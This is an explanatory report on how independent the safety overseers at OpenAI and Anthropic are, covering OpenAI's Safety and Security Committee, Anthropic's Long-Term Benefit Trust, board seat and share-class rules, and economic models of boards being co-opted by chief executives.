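# Independence and socialisation of safety directors and safety committee members at frontier AI developers

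## The people and bodies that oversee safety

Frontier AI developers are the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Some of them give outsiders a formal role in overseeing safety, such as deciding whether a new model is safe enough to release or choosing the directors responsible for such decisions. Safety overseers are the outside directors, trustees and committee members who have this role. How well they do the job depends partly on their independence, meaning their freedom from relationships that would compromise their judgement. It may also depend on socialisation, the process by which newcomers to a group learn and adopt its norms. An overseer who arrives with a fresh perspective could, after a few years of the same briefings and colleagues, come to see risk much as the managers do.

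Most of what the public knows about these arrangements comes from company announcements, the press, and the prospectus Anthropic filed in October 2026 before it went public. The law does not require the companies to publish much more. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes Ellen Aprill, an emerita professor of tax law at Loyola Law School, as saying that this makes it very hard to know how well such a company governs itself.

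### Boards, committees and public benefit corporations

A company's board of directors chooses and oversees the chief executive and other leaders, who hire and manage everyone else, as Anthropic explained in a 2023 account of its own governance. Shareholders elect the directors and can remove or sue them, and companies often pay directors in shares. These arrangements push directors towards the shareholders' financial interests.

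Boards divide their work among committees, which are small groups of directors who examine one subject, such as the accounts or executives' pay, in more depth than a full board meeting allows. A committee has whatever powers the board or the company's founding documents give it. Some committees decide matters themselves, while others study a question and send a recommendation to the full board, which may ignore it.

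Companies put outsiders on boards because managers would otherwise be judging their own work. Outsiders can question the chief executive more freely because their careers don't depend on that person, and they may know things that nobody inside the company does. An independent director is a board member who is not an employee or manager and who, in the board's assessment, has no relationship that would compromise their judgement.

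An independent director still answers to shareholders, though. Anthropic argued for a different design because of externalities, the costs and benefits that a transaction imposes on people who never agreed to it. Customers, workers and suppliers can bargain with a company over how it treats them, but people who breathe a factory's smoke, or whose savings depend on a bank that another bank's failure could bring down, mostly cannot. Anthropic argued that ordinary corporate governance serves the general public worse as these costs grow, and it thought AI might create externalities of unprecedented size.

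One partial remedy is the public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns, the interests of the people its conduct affects and a stated public purpose. Anthropic is a PBC, and so is OpenAI's commercial arm, OpenAI Group PBC. Anthropic's stated purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. PBC status gives legal cover to directors who want to turn money down. According to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus that it may delay or abandon opportunities for the sake of its purpose. PBC status does much less to influence directors who would rather take the money because, as Anthropic acknowledged in 2023, it does not make directors directly accountable to anyone besides shareholders. For that reason, Anthropic added the Long-Term Benefit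 Trust.

### Four kinds of body

Board committees, trusts, management groups and advisory councils may all discuss the safety of AI models, and they are easy to confuse. A useful way to distinguish them is to ask what happens when one of them objects to a model release that the chief executive wants.

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) is a board committee with the authority to halt a release. It belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI Group PBC and appoints its directors, so it sits one level above the company whose models it reviews. The restructuring agreements give it this power. They are the October 2025 terms on which the attorneys general of California and Delaware did not oppose OpenAI's change of structure. Anthropic's safety and risk committee belongs to the company's own board, and it is unclear whether the committee could stop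 a release. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he did not think he had seen any explicit mandate for such decisions to go to Anthropic's board.

A trust that elects directors works more slowly and indirectly. The Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), whose trustees hold no equity, elects directors to Anthropic's board through a special share, Class T. Its outside lawyers described this share as the foundation of the trust in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). The LTBT is legally a purpose trust, which means it exists to pursue an aim, in this case Anthropic's public purpose, rather than to enrich named beneficiaries. Trustees who objected to a release could advise against it. They could also replace the directors they elect, who hold a majority of the board's seats,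 and the new directors could then overrule or dismiss the chief executive. NDTV Profit points out that the trustees cannot do either directly. Anthropic did not expect them to intervene in day-to-day decisions and wanted them to focus on long-term questions, such as whether the company's leaders have reason to test future models carefully for catastrophic risks.

In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the prospectus, the blogger thezvi calls the LTBT a good governance body and not an AI safety body. The trust's changing membership partly supports this. The five trustees of 2023 included Paul Christiano, founder of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies how to keep advanced AI in line with human interests. By October 2026 only one of the five remained, Neil Buddy Shah, who runs a global health organisation, and the other trustees came from security policy, central banking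 and astrophysics. Choosing good directors may not require technical knowledge of AI, but that knowledge would help with the trustees' other task of advising Anthropic on the risks of its models.

A management safety group consists of company staff. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group assesses a model's risks and recommends safeguards. The chief executive, Sam Altman, or a designee then decides whether the model is safe enough to release. An objection from the group may strongly influence that decision, since its members probably know the model better than any director. But they work for the person they advise, and they are not safety overseers in the sense used here.

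An advisory council has outside members but no power over decisions, so those it advises can ignore its advice. JASON, a group of independent scientists that advises the US government on defence and technology, is an example from outside the AI industry. In 2024, OpenAI said it would also consult two individual outsiders, the former cybersecurity officials Rob Joyce and John Carlin, on safety and security.

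### How OpenAI's committee changed in 2024

The SSC has changed form since OpenAI (2024) announced it on 28 May 2024, when it was a mixture of board committee and management group. Four directors led it: Bret Taylor (listed as chair), Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and Altman. The other members were five staff, the chief scientist and the heads of preparedness, safety systems, alignment science and security. The committee had 90 days to review OpenAI's safety processes before making recommendations to the full board.

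OpenAI formed the committee just after disbanding its Superalignment team, which worked on the long-term risks of AI. Jan Leike, one of the team's two leaders, had left complaining that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products". Observer reported that the staff members of the new committee had all taken Altman's side when the board dismissed him in November 2023. Two had resigned in protest and returned with him, and the other three had signed a letter threatening to leave. Sarah Kreps, a professor of government at Cornell University, told Observer that with Altman leading the group, she did not expect the other members to have anything close to an equal voice. She was making a prediction about a committee that had barely met, but the objection to its design was sound, because a chief executive who sits on a committee that reviews his company's safety decisions is reviewing his own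 work.

Two more directors joined, Paul Nakasone in June and Zico Kolter in August. On 16 September, OpenAI published the results of the review in *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024). Its first recommendation was that the committee become an independent committee of the board, with Kolter as chair and D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman as members. Altman, Taylor and the staff were no longer on it. Fortune (2024) described the new committee's powers as a step up from making recommendations, since it could now supervise safety evaluations and delay a launch until safety concerns were addressed. OpenAI was a little more guarded, saying the committee would oversee launches "along with the full board".

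The change removed insiders but added no one new. All four members of the independent committee had served on the earlier version with Altman, though Kolter had done so for little more than a month. As far as OpenAI's announcements show, the committee then gained no new member until Christiano joined in September 2026. By then the restructuring had made it a committee of the Foundation's board.

### Who sits where in December 2026

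The OpenAI Foundation confirmed Kolter as chair when it announced Christiano's appointment. It did not list the other members, so the source for D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman's membership is OpenAI's September 2024 statement, and any of them could have left since.

The trust's membership has changed more. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court, became a trustee in January 2026 and left in August to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer. Kahn, in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (2026), reported on 21 October that Stubbs had filled one of two empty seats, leaving four trustees and one vacancy. The information on the safety and risk committee comes from Anthropic's prospectus, as reported in a Reuters story carried by KSL.

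| Body | Member | Background | Latest record |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSC (OpenAI Foundation) | Zico Kolter, chair | Professor of computer science at Carnegie Mellon University; works on AI safety and robustness | OpenAI Foundation, September 2026 |
| | Paul Christiano | Founder of the Alignment Research Center; led alignment research at OpenAI, 2017–2021; adviser at the US government's AI standards centre | OpenAI Foundation, September 2026 |
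| | Adam D'Angelo | Co-founder and chief executive of Quora, a question-and-answer website | OpenAI, September 2024 |
| | Paul Nakasone | Retired US Army general | OpenAI, September 2024 |
| | Nicole Seligman | Former general counsel of Sony | OpenAI, September 2024 |
| LTBT (Anthropic) | Neil Buddy Shah, chair | Chief executive of the Clinton Health Access Initiative | Kahn, October 2026 |
| | Richard Fontaine | Chief executive of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank | Kahn, October 2026 |
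| | Ben Bernanke | Former chair of the US Federal Reserve | Kahn, October 2026 |
| | Christopher Stubbs | Harvard astrophysicist and former dean of science; member of JASON | Kahn, October 2026 |
| | Vacant | | |
| Safety and risk committee (Anthropic's board) | Vas Narasimhan | Chief executive of the drug company Novartis | KSL, October 2026 |
| | Chris Liddell | Former White House official under President Trump | KSL, October 2026 |

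Narasimhan and Liddell sit on Anthropic's seven-member board. In April 2026, the company listed the other members as chief executive Dario Amodei, president Daniela Amodei, Yasmin Razavi, Jay Kreps and Reed Hastings. Narasimhan joined that month, giving trust-appointed directors a majority.

Alphabet (which owns Google DeepMind), Meta, Microsoft and SpaceX (which owns xAI) also develop advanced AI. Their absence from the table does not mean their boards have no AI safety committee.

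### Three senses of independence

OpenAI describes its committee as independent, and Anthropic describes its trustees the same way. The word can refer to a person's status, finances or judgement, and someone may be independent in one of these ways but not another.

Independence of status means holding no job in the company's management. The SSC gained this in September 2024, when Altman and the staff left it. Independence of status can also depend on which boards a person sits on. Many of the Foundation's directors also sit on the board of OpenAI Group PBC, the company they are supposed to control. Kolter sits only on the Foundation's board, and Christiano attends the company's board as a non-voting observer.

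Financial independence means having no money to gain or lose from a decision. Anthropic's trustees hold no equity, and the Class T share carries no right to profits, so they lose nothing as investors if a release is delayed. Aprill worries about the directors who sit on both of OpenAI's boards, because "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". Overseers can also have financial interests other than equity. Cuéllar held no equity as a trustee, but he went straight from the trust to a job in which he reports to Anthropic's president, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic appoints Mariano-Florentino Cuellar as first global affairs chief*. Nothing suggests that the prospect of a job affected anything he did as a trustee, but a rule against owning shares does not address the possibility that an overseer hopes to be hired.

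Independence of judgement is harder to establish. It means forming one's own view of a risk and acting on it when managers and colleagues disagree. Companies vouch for it in the people they appoint. Daniela Amodei praised Stubbs for following the evidence when it "went against the prevailing wisdom of the field", and the OpenAI Foundation called Christiano an independent voice on whether the industry's safeguards are adequate. This praise is weak evidence because it comes from the organisations these people will oversee. Frazier described the choice of Anthropic's trustees as "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals", and noted that the company's founders had helped pick the first trustees.

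Christiano's case shows how much independence of status and independence of judgement can differ. He once worked for OpenAI, which a strict test of status might count against him. Yet he wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He added that his joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices. This statement is better evidence of independent judgement than a compliment from the Foundation, but it dates from the week he joined, before the committee's work or its other members had much chance to influence him.

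## How members are chosen, paid and removed

An overseer's independence depends partly on who can remove them. At an ordinary listed company, shareholders have that power, although the board proposes the candidates they vote on, usually on the advice of a nominating committee. Where one person holds most of the votes, as Mark Zuckerberg does at Meta, the directors who are supposed to oversee him keep their seats only as long as he agrees. SpaceX's recent public offering also concentrated power in Elon Musk, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*.

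OpenAI and Anthropic have both moved much of the power to choose members away from investors. OpenAI gave it to a nonprofit's board, and Anthropic divided it between a trust and the company's founders. Agreements with two attorneys general, Anthropic's filings, company statements and news reports describe the rules, some of which were still private in October 2026.

### OpenAI's two boards

The OpenAI Foundation has no shareholders, and its sitting directors choose and announce new directors, as they did with Christiano. This keeps investors out of the decision, but the directors could keep choosing people who think as they do, with no outside voters to correct them.

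The Foundation's board then appoints the board of OpenAI Group PBC, under rules set out in the restructuring agreements, one for each state. The California Attorney General (2025) signed a memorandum of understanding with the nonprofit on 27 October 2025, in which OpenAI made several undertakings. Disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and neither side can end the agreement without the other's written consent.

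Attorney General Kathy Jennings of Delaware, where OpenAI's nonprofit is incorporated, issued a statement of no objection to the recapitalization. *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (Delaware Department of Justice, 2025) lists the commitments she obtained in return. Jennings had a particular reason to be involved because Delaware law makes the attorney general the representative of a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are all of humanity.

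Both documents give the Foundation the "sole" power to appoint PBC directors. They also give it the power to remove directors, but don't call that power "sole", so the wording allows someone else to share it. The Foundation has these powers for as long as it holds the special class of shares that carries them. The PBC needs the Foundation's written approval to create most other kinds of share that could vote on directors.

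The Foundation can give up its power to appoint, but must first give the California attorney general 21 days' notice. The attorney general can then hire experts at the Foundation's expense to examine the change. Neither attorney general votes on who becomes a director of the Foundation or the PBC.

The PBC also has its own nominating and governance committee, made up entirely of independent directors. Presumably the committee suggests names, but the California agreement does not specify how its work fits with the Foundation's sole power to appoint directors. Independent directors must form a majority of the PBC's board, and that board decides who counts as independent.

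The Foundation's directors have the formal power to replace the company's directors whenever they lose confidence in them. But many directors sit on both boards, and Bret Taylor chairs both. These directors would be voting on their own seats at the company.

The California agreement tries to limit the problem by requiring directors who serve on both boards to attend a yearly course on their duties to each, so that they put the mission ahead of private interests. The PBC's chief compliance officer gives the course with outside lawyers, so an officer of the company helps teach these directors how to oversee it.

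A stronger measure is to bar some safety committee members from the company's board. The chair of the SSC must be a director of the Foundation and cannot be a director of the PBC, but can observe all the PBC's board and committee meetings. The person who leads safety reviews therefore has no formal responsibility for the company's commercial results.

But the rule covers only the chair, so other SSC members may sit on the PBC's board. The agreements give the chair no fixed term and no protection against removal. California's version named Kolter as chair at the time of the restructuring, but the Foundation's board could presumably replace him with any Foundation director who is not on the PBC's board.

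Directors can also lose their seats without a formal removal. After OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, investors and staff campaigned for his return. Within days he was back and two of the directors who had dismissed him had resigned, as TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* recounted.

### The deadline for a second nonprofit-only director

The agreements gave OpenAI a year from the restructuring, until late October 2026, to have a second Foundation director with no seat on the PBC's board. The two states worded this differently. Delaware's version calls for at least two Foundation directors, including the SSC's chair, who do not serve on the PBC's board. California's calls for "at least one current NFP director", in addition to the chair, to serve only on the Foundation's board. (NFP, for "not-for-profit", is the agreement's name for the nonprofit.)

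Christiano joined the Foundation's board in September 2026, shortly before the deadline. He and Kolter make two, so his appointment meets the Delaware commitment. His role as an observer at the PBC should not disqualify him, because the agreements let the SSC's chair observe the same meetings and still treat the chair as outside the PBC's board.

Christiano's appointment meets California's version if "current" means a director in office at the deadline. If it means one in office when OpenAI signed the agreement in October 2025, he does not qualify, and someone who was already on the Foundation's board then would have to serve only on that board.

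The stricter reading fits the text better. Anyone who serves on a board is a current director of it, so the word "current" adds nothing on the looser reading. But the two attorneys general coordinated their reviews, and Delaware's version has no such limit, which suggests they cared more about how many directors were separate from the company than about when those directors had joined. The OpenAI Foundation said that Christiano's appointment built on its commitments to both offices, but did not say that any existing director had left the PBC's board.

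The choice of reading makes little difference to the balance of votes. Suppose the Foundation's board has eight directors, seven of whom also sit on the company's board. If one of the seven leaves the company's board, six of the eight still sit on both. If someone who is not on the company's board joins the Foundation's board instead, seven of nine do. Either way, directors who sit on both boards hold at least three-quarters of the votes on the board that is supposed to control the company.

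### Anthropic's trustees and the directors they elect

Anthropic's trustees choose directors but do not sit on the board themselves. The founders helped to pick the first trustees, and the trustees have since chosen their own successors in consultation with the company.

*Anthropic's corporate structure*, by a blogger writing as loops (2026), quotes Anthropic's statement that trustees serve one-year terms and that the existing trustees elect future ones. On that description, trustees who no longer have their colleagues' confidence can lose their places when their terms end. The trust agreement may contain further rules on selection or removal, but it was not public when loops wrote on 7 October.

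Like the OpenAI Foundation's board, the LTBT is a small group that chooses its own new members. The difference is that none of the LTBT's four trustees sits on the Anthropic board they help to choose, so they would not be voting on their own seats if they removed a director.

The trust can generally use its single Class T share to elect and remove the "Class T directors", according to the front page of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The share has no vote on other matters put to shareholders as a whole.

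Under the company's rules before it went public, Anthropic also had to notify the trustees before certain major actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. The trustees could not forbid the action themselves, but as loops pointed out, they could try to stop it through the directors they had elected.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust acquired its board seats slowly. In *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Anthropic announced in 2023 that the trustees would choose a growing share of the board and eventually a majority. Late that year, an Anthropic spokesperson told TheWrap for *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity* that the trust elected one of five directors and would later elect three.

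Anthropic's certificate of incorporation, its founding legal document, set the last step for 24 May 2027 or, if earlier, eight months after the board determined that the company had raised $6 billion. The timing therefore depended partly on a decision by the board whose membership was going to change.

The trust appointed Jay Kreps, chief executive of the software company Confluent, in 2024. Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix, followed in May 2025 (Advanced Television, *Netflix’s Hastings appointed to Anthropic board*, 2025). By 2026 the board had grown to seven seats, so a majority required four. Liddell joined in February 2026. Anthropic's announcement did not say who had chosen him, but loops concluded by elimination that it was the trust. Narasimhan's appointment in April gave the trust its fourth appointee and therefore a majority.

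That majority lasted little more than a month. Kreps stepped down in May, presumably because of a conflict of interest, according to loops, and the trust had not replaced him by 7 October. During those months the trust had the right to fill four of the seven seats but had elected only three of the six directors in office.

With the seat empty, the board had six directors and its votes could tie. Under the rules that loops described, the chief executive could break a tie if he was a director and had no conflict of interest in the matter. If the three directors elected by the trust had voted against the other three, Dario Amodei would usually have decided the result. The trustees could have prevented this by filling the seat.

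### The founders' share

The public offering in November 2026 created a second centre of power at Anthropic, which now has five classes of share. The public can buy only Class A shares, which carry one vote each. Class N shares, mainly for business partners, have no general voting rights. Employees other than the founders receive Class E shares, which carry votes only on certain matters.

Founder LLC, whose members are Anthropic's seven co-founders, holds a single Class F share. That share always carries 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to shareholders generally, including the election of directors other than the Class T directors. Its number of votes therefore changes with the number of Class A votes. If all the Class A shares together carry V votes, the Class F share carries V × 0.501 ÷ 0.499, or about 1.004 V.

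Selling new shares therefore cannot dilute the founders' voting control. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares the arrangement with those of Meta, Musk's companies and the New York Times. The Times is the closest comparison for the LTBT because a family trust holds shares that elect most of its board.

The seven founders control the Class F share through Founder LLC, where each has one vote. A majority usually decides how the company casts its 50.1% of the vote, so four founders who agree can settle most questions. Some decisions need a larger majority, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*, an account of the final prospectus. If the founders cannot reach a majority, Founder LLC generally divides its votes in the same proportions as the Class A shareholders' votes, subject to a quorum. Dario and Daniela Amodei hold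 two of the seven votes, so they need at least two other founders to form a majority.

The founders also have a great deal of money at stake. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists each of them with 241 million to 246 million Class A shares at the end of September 2026, including some stock options. They can vote these shares individually, in addition to their votes in Founder LLC. The Straits Times reported that Anthropic's leaders had pledged to give 80% of their equity to charity. The pledge reduces what they would gain from a higher share price, but the remaining 20% is still a large fortune.

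### The nominating committee and the seventh seat

The trust's power over the board also affects how the director nomination rules of Nasdaq, where Anthropic's shares are listed, apply to the company. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors to control the nomination of new directors, but it exempts a "controlled company", in which a single holder or group has more than half of the votes for electing directors.

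The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) reported that the trust's power to elect most of the board makes Anthropic a controlled company. Anthropic is using the exemption that comes with this status to put Daniela Amodei, its president, on the board's nominating and corporate governance committee. The trust is meant to be independent of management, but its power over the board has allowed a manager to join the committee that considers future directors.

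The trust apparently needs the nominating committee's consent to fill one of its four seats, the seventh on the board, which thezvi describes as "trickier" than the rest. If so, Daniela Amodei's membership of the committee matters, because the trust can choose three directors freely but must negotiate over the one who would give it a majority. How much it matters depends on who else sits on the committee and whether one member can block a candidate. If the other members are directors the trust appointed, the committee might readily consent even if she objects.

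### What overseers are paid

Pay can also make overseers dependent on a company, since someone who relies on a large fee may be reluctant to risk losing it. OpenAI's restructuring agreements do not set or cap its overseers' pay. The California agreement requires OpenAI's public benefit corporation to have conflict-of-interest policies and a pay committee of independent directors, but it does not bar members of the Safety and Security Committee from taking fees from the corporation or owning its shares.

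US charities must file a public annual tax return that reports their directors' pay, including any from related organisations. The Foundation's returns should therefore show what its directors receive, though only after a delay.

Anthropic's rule is clearer, since its trustees hold no equity. The rule does not cover whether they receive a fee, how large it is or who sets it. A modest fee fixed in advance would do little harm to a trustee's independence, but a fee that managers could raise or withhold each year would give them some influence over the trustees who are supposed to check them.

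The rule also covers only the trustees and does not stop the directors they elect from owning shares. As a listed company, Anthropic has to disclose its directors' pay, but trustees are not directors, so the disclosure requirement may not apply to them.

### Replacing a majority of the board

To see what the trust can do, suppose its trustees decide that Anthropic's board has become too willing to accept risk, partly because of the directors they elected. They want four new people on the seven-member board. The table shows the seats as of October 2026 and the voting rules that have applied since the public offering. The empty seat is assumed to be the one that needs the nominating committee's consent.

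| Seat | Director | Who fills the seat | Can the trust replace the director alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dario Amodei | Shareholders, with 50.1% of votes held by Founder LLC | No |
| 2 | Daniela Amodei | Shareholders, with 50.1% of votes held by Founder LLC | No |
| 3 | Yasmin Razavi | Shareholders, with 50.1% of votes held by Founder LLC | No |
| 4 | Reed Hastings | The trust | Yes |
| 5 | Chris Liddell | The trust | Yes |
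| 6 | Vas Narasimhan | The trust | Yes |
| 7 | Vacant | The trust, apparently with the nominating committee's consent | No |

The trustees must first agree among themselves. If they decide by simple majority, three of the four must support the plan.

They then remove Hastings, Liddell and Narasimhan and elect three replacements. Liddell and Narasimhan are the only members of the board's safety and risk committee, so the committee would have no members until the board appointed new ones, who would need time to learn about Anthropic's models.

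The new directors now hold three of the six occupied seats, so the trustees need to fill the seventh to give them a majority. If the nominating committee consents to the trustees' candidate, the new directors can win a vote four to three. If it refuses, the board can split three to three. The chief executive would decide most tied votes if the tie-break that loops described survived the public offering.

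Dismissing the chief executive would be the trust's most important decision, and that vote would be different because he would have a conflict of interest and could not break the tie. Delaware's default rule is that a decision needs a majority of the directors present. Three votes would therefore not be enough if Dario Amodei stayed in the meeting without voting, since six directors would be present, but they would be enough if he left and only five remained.

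The trustees can elect directors who share their concerns and remove those who disappoint them, but they could not tell the four new directors how to vote. TheWrap expected these directors to feel torn, since they would have responsibilities to shareholders but would not easily forget who had nominated them. The four would have a majority of one, so the trust would lose a vote if any of them sided with the other directors.

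### How strong is the trust?

According to thezvi's reading of the prospectus, the founders can also overrule the LTBT if they act together with the employees. The employees would probably vote through their Class E shares, whose votes depend almost entirely on how many shares each person has pledged to charity. The staff with the most votes would therefore be those who had given up the most personal profit, but they would still work for the founders. OpenAI's staff rallied to Altman when his board dismissed him, so an employee vote may not be much of a barrier when a popular chief executive's job is at risk.

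Critics doubted the trust's strength long before the founders' share existed. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that shareholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish the trust, and that Anthropic had not published the terms. It concluded that Anthropic had not shown that the trust could do anything shareholders disliked. The LessWrong version added that the trust is meant to resist people with enormous financial incentives, which is hard, and that an agreement could leave it weak even if nobody had intended that.

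Two years later, loops found no override in Anthropic's certificate of incorporation, as it stood before the public offering. Shareholders could convert the Class T share into ordinary shares only with the consent of the trust and of large majorities of several classes of shareholder. So loops concluded that any way of dismantling the trust had to be in the unpublished trust agreement. The LTBT was also a party to an unpublished voting agreement, which loops thought might oblige the trustees to appoint directors in certain ways.

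Anthropic has defended letting shareholders override the trustees. In its 2023 account, it called the trust an experiment and said that shareholders could change it without the trustees' consent only by a very large majority, which would rise as the trust gained seats. It is reasonable for a company trying an untested form of governance to want a way to repair mistakes. Outsiders could assess Anthropic's case more easily if they knew how large the majority had to be and who could vote.

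In June 2026, *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) reported a warning from Harvard Law that public investors would be able to block the company's mission. The founders' share now limits Class A shareholders to 49.9% of the general vote, so they cannot outvote the founders even if they all agree. This protects the trust from investors who want faster profits, but not from the founders, who manage the company whose risks the trustees are supposed to watch.

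Anthropic has also described the trust differently to different audiences. When it announced Bernanke's appointment, Anthropic said the LTBT existed partly to provide "a check on how Anthropic develops and deploys AI". Yet TIME reported that when investors and customers asked in November 2023 whether Anthropic's chief executive could be suddenly removed as Altman had been, its general counsel, Brian Israel, told them that it could not happen there. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who had spoken with Anthropic while it was designing the trust, told TheWrap that she could imagine something similar at Anthropic, though she also said that stability was central to the design.

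Both of Anthropic's descriptions can be accurate if the trust works slowly, by changing the kind of people who sit on the board. But a trust that could never get a chief executive dismissed would be a weak check on one who ignored its advice. In the example above, the trust could do so only with the nominating committee's cooperation or a favourable rule on who may attend the meeting, and founders and employees acting together might overrule it first. On this evidence, the trust has real power over who sits on the board but much less power to force a decision the founders oppose.

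The balance would shift in the trust's favour if at least five of the seven founders left. Under the final prospectus as Libnanews described it, the Class F share begins to lapse once there have been fewer than three eligible founders for 90 days in a row. After a further 450 days, Anthropic takes the share back without payment, and the employees' Class E shares expire with it. The trust would keep its right to appoint the majority of directors, and Class A shareholders would elect the rest. The board would be divided into three groups serving staggered three-year terms.

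## How a chief executive's influence over appointments changes a board

A board can become less independent without any director changing their mind. Imagine nine directors, six of whom would vote against the chief executive if they thought a product was unsafe. Two of the six retire, and the chief executive gets both seats filled with people who usually agree with him. Only four of the nine would now oppose him.

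Economists have studied this kind of selection mainly at large listed US companies. Their work concerns shareholders' money and chief executives' jobs, and does not measure how boards handle safety. It still applies to AI developers in one respect, because a chief executive who can influence board appointments can influence who later judges him.

### Choosing similar people

Chief executives rarely appoint directors outright, but *Co-opted Boards* (Coles, Daniel and Naveen, 2014) points out that they at least approve the list of candidates, and that shareholders almost always elect everyone on it. The paper cites Finkelstein and Hambrick, who argued that chief executives can win over a board by adding sympathetic directors, and Hwang and Kim, who suggested that chief executives favour people with similar views or shared social ties. *Two Decades of Board Co-Option Research*, a review of later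 studies, describes the same pattern and adds that they favour people with similar work ethics. Chief executives can do this without intending to weaken the board, because people tend to know others in their own network and often think well of the judgement of those who agree with them.

A chief executive can influence appointments through the nominating committee. Shivdasani and Yermack found in 1999 that companies whose chief executives helped select directors appointed fewer independent outsiders and more outsiders with ties to the company. Stock exchanges later required independent nominating committees. In Coles and colleagues' sample, the share of companies with the chief executive on the committee, or with no committee, fell from about 54% in 1998 to 1.9% in 2010.

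Daniela Amodei's place on Anthropic's nominating committee therefore resembles a practice that had almost disappeared from large American companies, although she is not the chief executive. Taking her off the committee might not change much, because informal influence may matter more than a formal role. Coles and colleagues found that a chief executive's formal role in nominations was unrelated to pay or to how readily boards dismissed poor performers.

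### How a successful chief executive gains influence

Benjamin Hermalin and Michael Weisbach explained where such influence could come from in *Endogenously Chosen Boards of Directors and Their Monitoring of the CEO* (1998). In their model, directors bargain with the chief executive over vacancies, and the chief executive's bargaining power depends on how able he seems compared with possible successors. Hermalin and Weisbach (2017), in *Assessing Managerial Ability*, set out the steps:

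1. A new chief executive takes office. Nobody yet knows his ability, which means the profit the company can expect under him.
2. The company reports its first earnings. The directors update their estimate of his ability and may replace him.
3. If they want to keep him, the two sides bargain over his pay and over who will fill vacancies on the board. If they cannot agree, the board hires someone else.
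4. The new board decides how closely to monitor him. More effort gives it a better chance of obtaining a private signal about his ability.
5. If the board obtains the signal, it updates its estimate again and keeps or dismisses him.
6. The company reports its second earnings.

The directors update by taking a weighted average of what they believed and what they have just learned:

new estimate = (τ × old estimate + κ × signal) ÷ (τ + κ)

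Here τ is the precision of the old estimate and κ is the precision of the signal. Precision is one divided by the variance, so a noisy signal gets little weight. Each update adds κ to τ, so the next equally precise signal changes the directors' estimate less.

Suppose an average replacement has an ability of zero, and the initial estimate and each signal have a precision of 1. In the first year, the company earns $20 million more than it would expect to earn under an average chief executive. The directors' estimate of the chief executive's ability becomes (1 × 0 + 1 × 20) ÷ 2, or $10 million, with a precision of 2. A private signal of y million dollars would change the estimate to (2 × 10 + y) ÷ 3. This is below zero only if y is below −20, so the directors would dismiss this chief executive only after very bad news.

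The table compares him with a newcomer and with someone whose first year was only slightly better than average. It assumes that a precision of 1 corresponds to a standard deviation of $10 million.

| Chief executive | Directors' estimate | Signal that leads to dismissal | Chance of such a signal | Expected gain from obtaining a signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New, no results yet | $0 | Below $0 | 50% | $2.8 million |
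| First year $5 million above average | $2.5 million | Below −$5 million | 27% | $0.7 million |
| First year $20 million above average | $10 million | Below −$20 million | 0.7% | About $10,000 |

The last column shows why directors monitor a successful chief executive less. Monitoring is unlikely to reveal anything that would change their decision, so it is hardly worth the effort.

The composition of the board matters because monitoring also places a personal burden on directors, such as the discomfort of questioning a friend. Hermalin and Weisbach write this burden as ℓ × d(p), where p is the chance of obtaining the signal, d(p) is the effort needed to achieve it and ℓ measures the board's lack of independence. Directors increase their effort until the expected gain from a signal equals ℓ × d′(p), the rate at which the burden grows as p rises. A less independent board has a higher ℓ and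 therefore monitors less.

In the model, independent directors agree to add less independent ones because they lose very little from a small drop in monitoring. For the chief executive in the middle row, assume that d(p) = −ln(1 − p) − p and that the existing directors' ideal is a 50% chance of obtaining the signal. If new colleagues reduce the chance to 45%, the existing directors lose only about $3,000 by their own reckoning, because they were already nearly indifferent about the last bit of effort. The chief executive's risk of dismissal falls by 5% × 27%, or 1.35 percentage points, which is worth $135,000 to him if he values keeping his job at $10 million. Giving him that benefit in cash would cost the company the full amount, so the directors would rather fill the vacancy with someone less independent.

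The directors in this model are rational and well informed, and they knowingly give up some independence to keep a chief executive they value. Hermalin and Weisbach predict that boards become less independent the longer a chief executive serves, especially after strong results, and they report that the pattern of directors joining and leaving American boards fits this. They also predict that more independent boards are more willing to dismiss a chief executive for poor performance, which a 1988 study by Weisbach supports.

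In the model, a chief executive gains influence by being good for profits. At an AI developer, a product that sells well could give him more say over board vacancies. The directors might then monitor him less closely on safety too, even though good sales are little evidence that he takes safety seriously.

### Measuring co-option

Hermalin and Weisbach's ℓ is hard to observe. Coles and colleagues used something easier to count, the share of directors who joined after the current chief executive took office:

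co-option = directors appointed after the chief executive took office ÷ board size

They also counted the independent directors who were there before the chief executive:

independence that is not co-opted = independent directors already on the board when the chief executive took office ÷ board size

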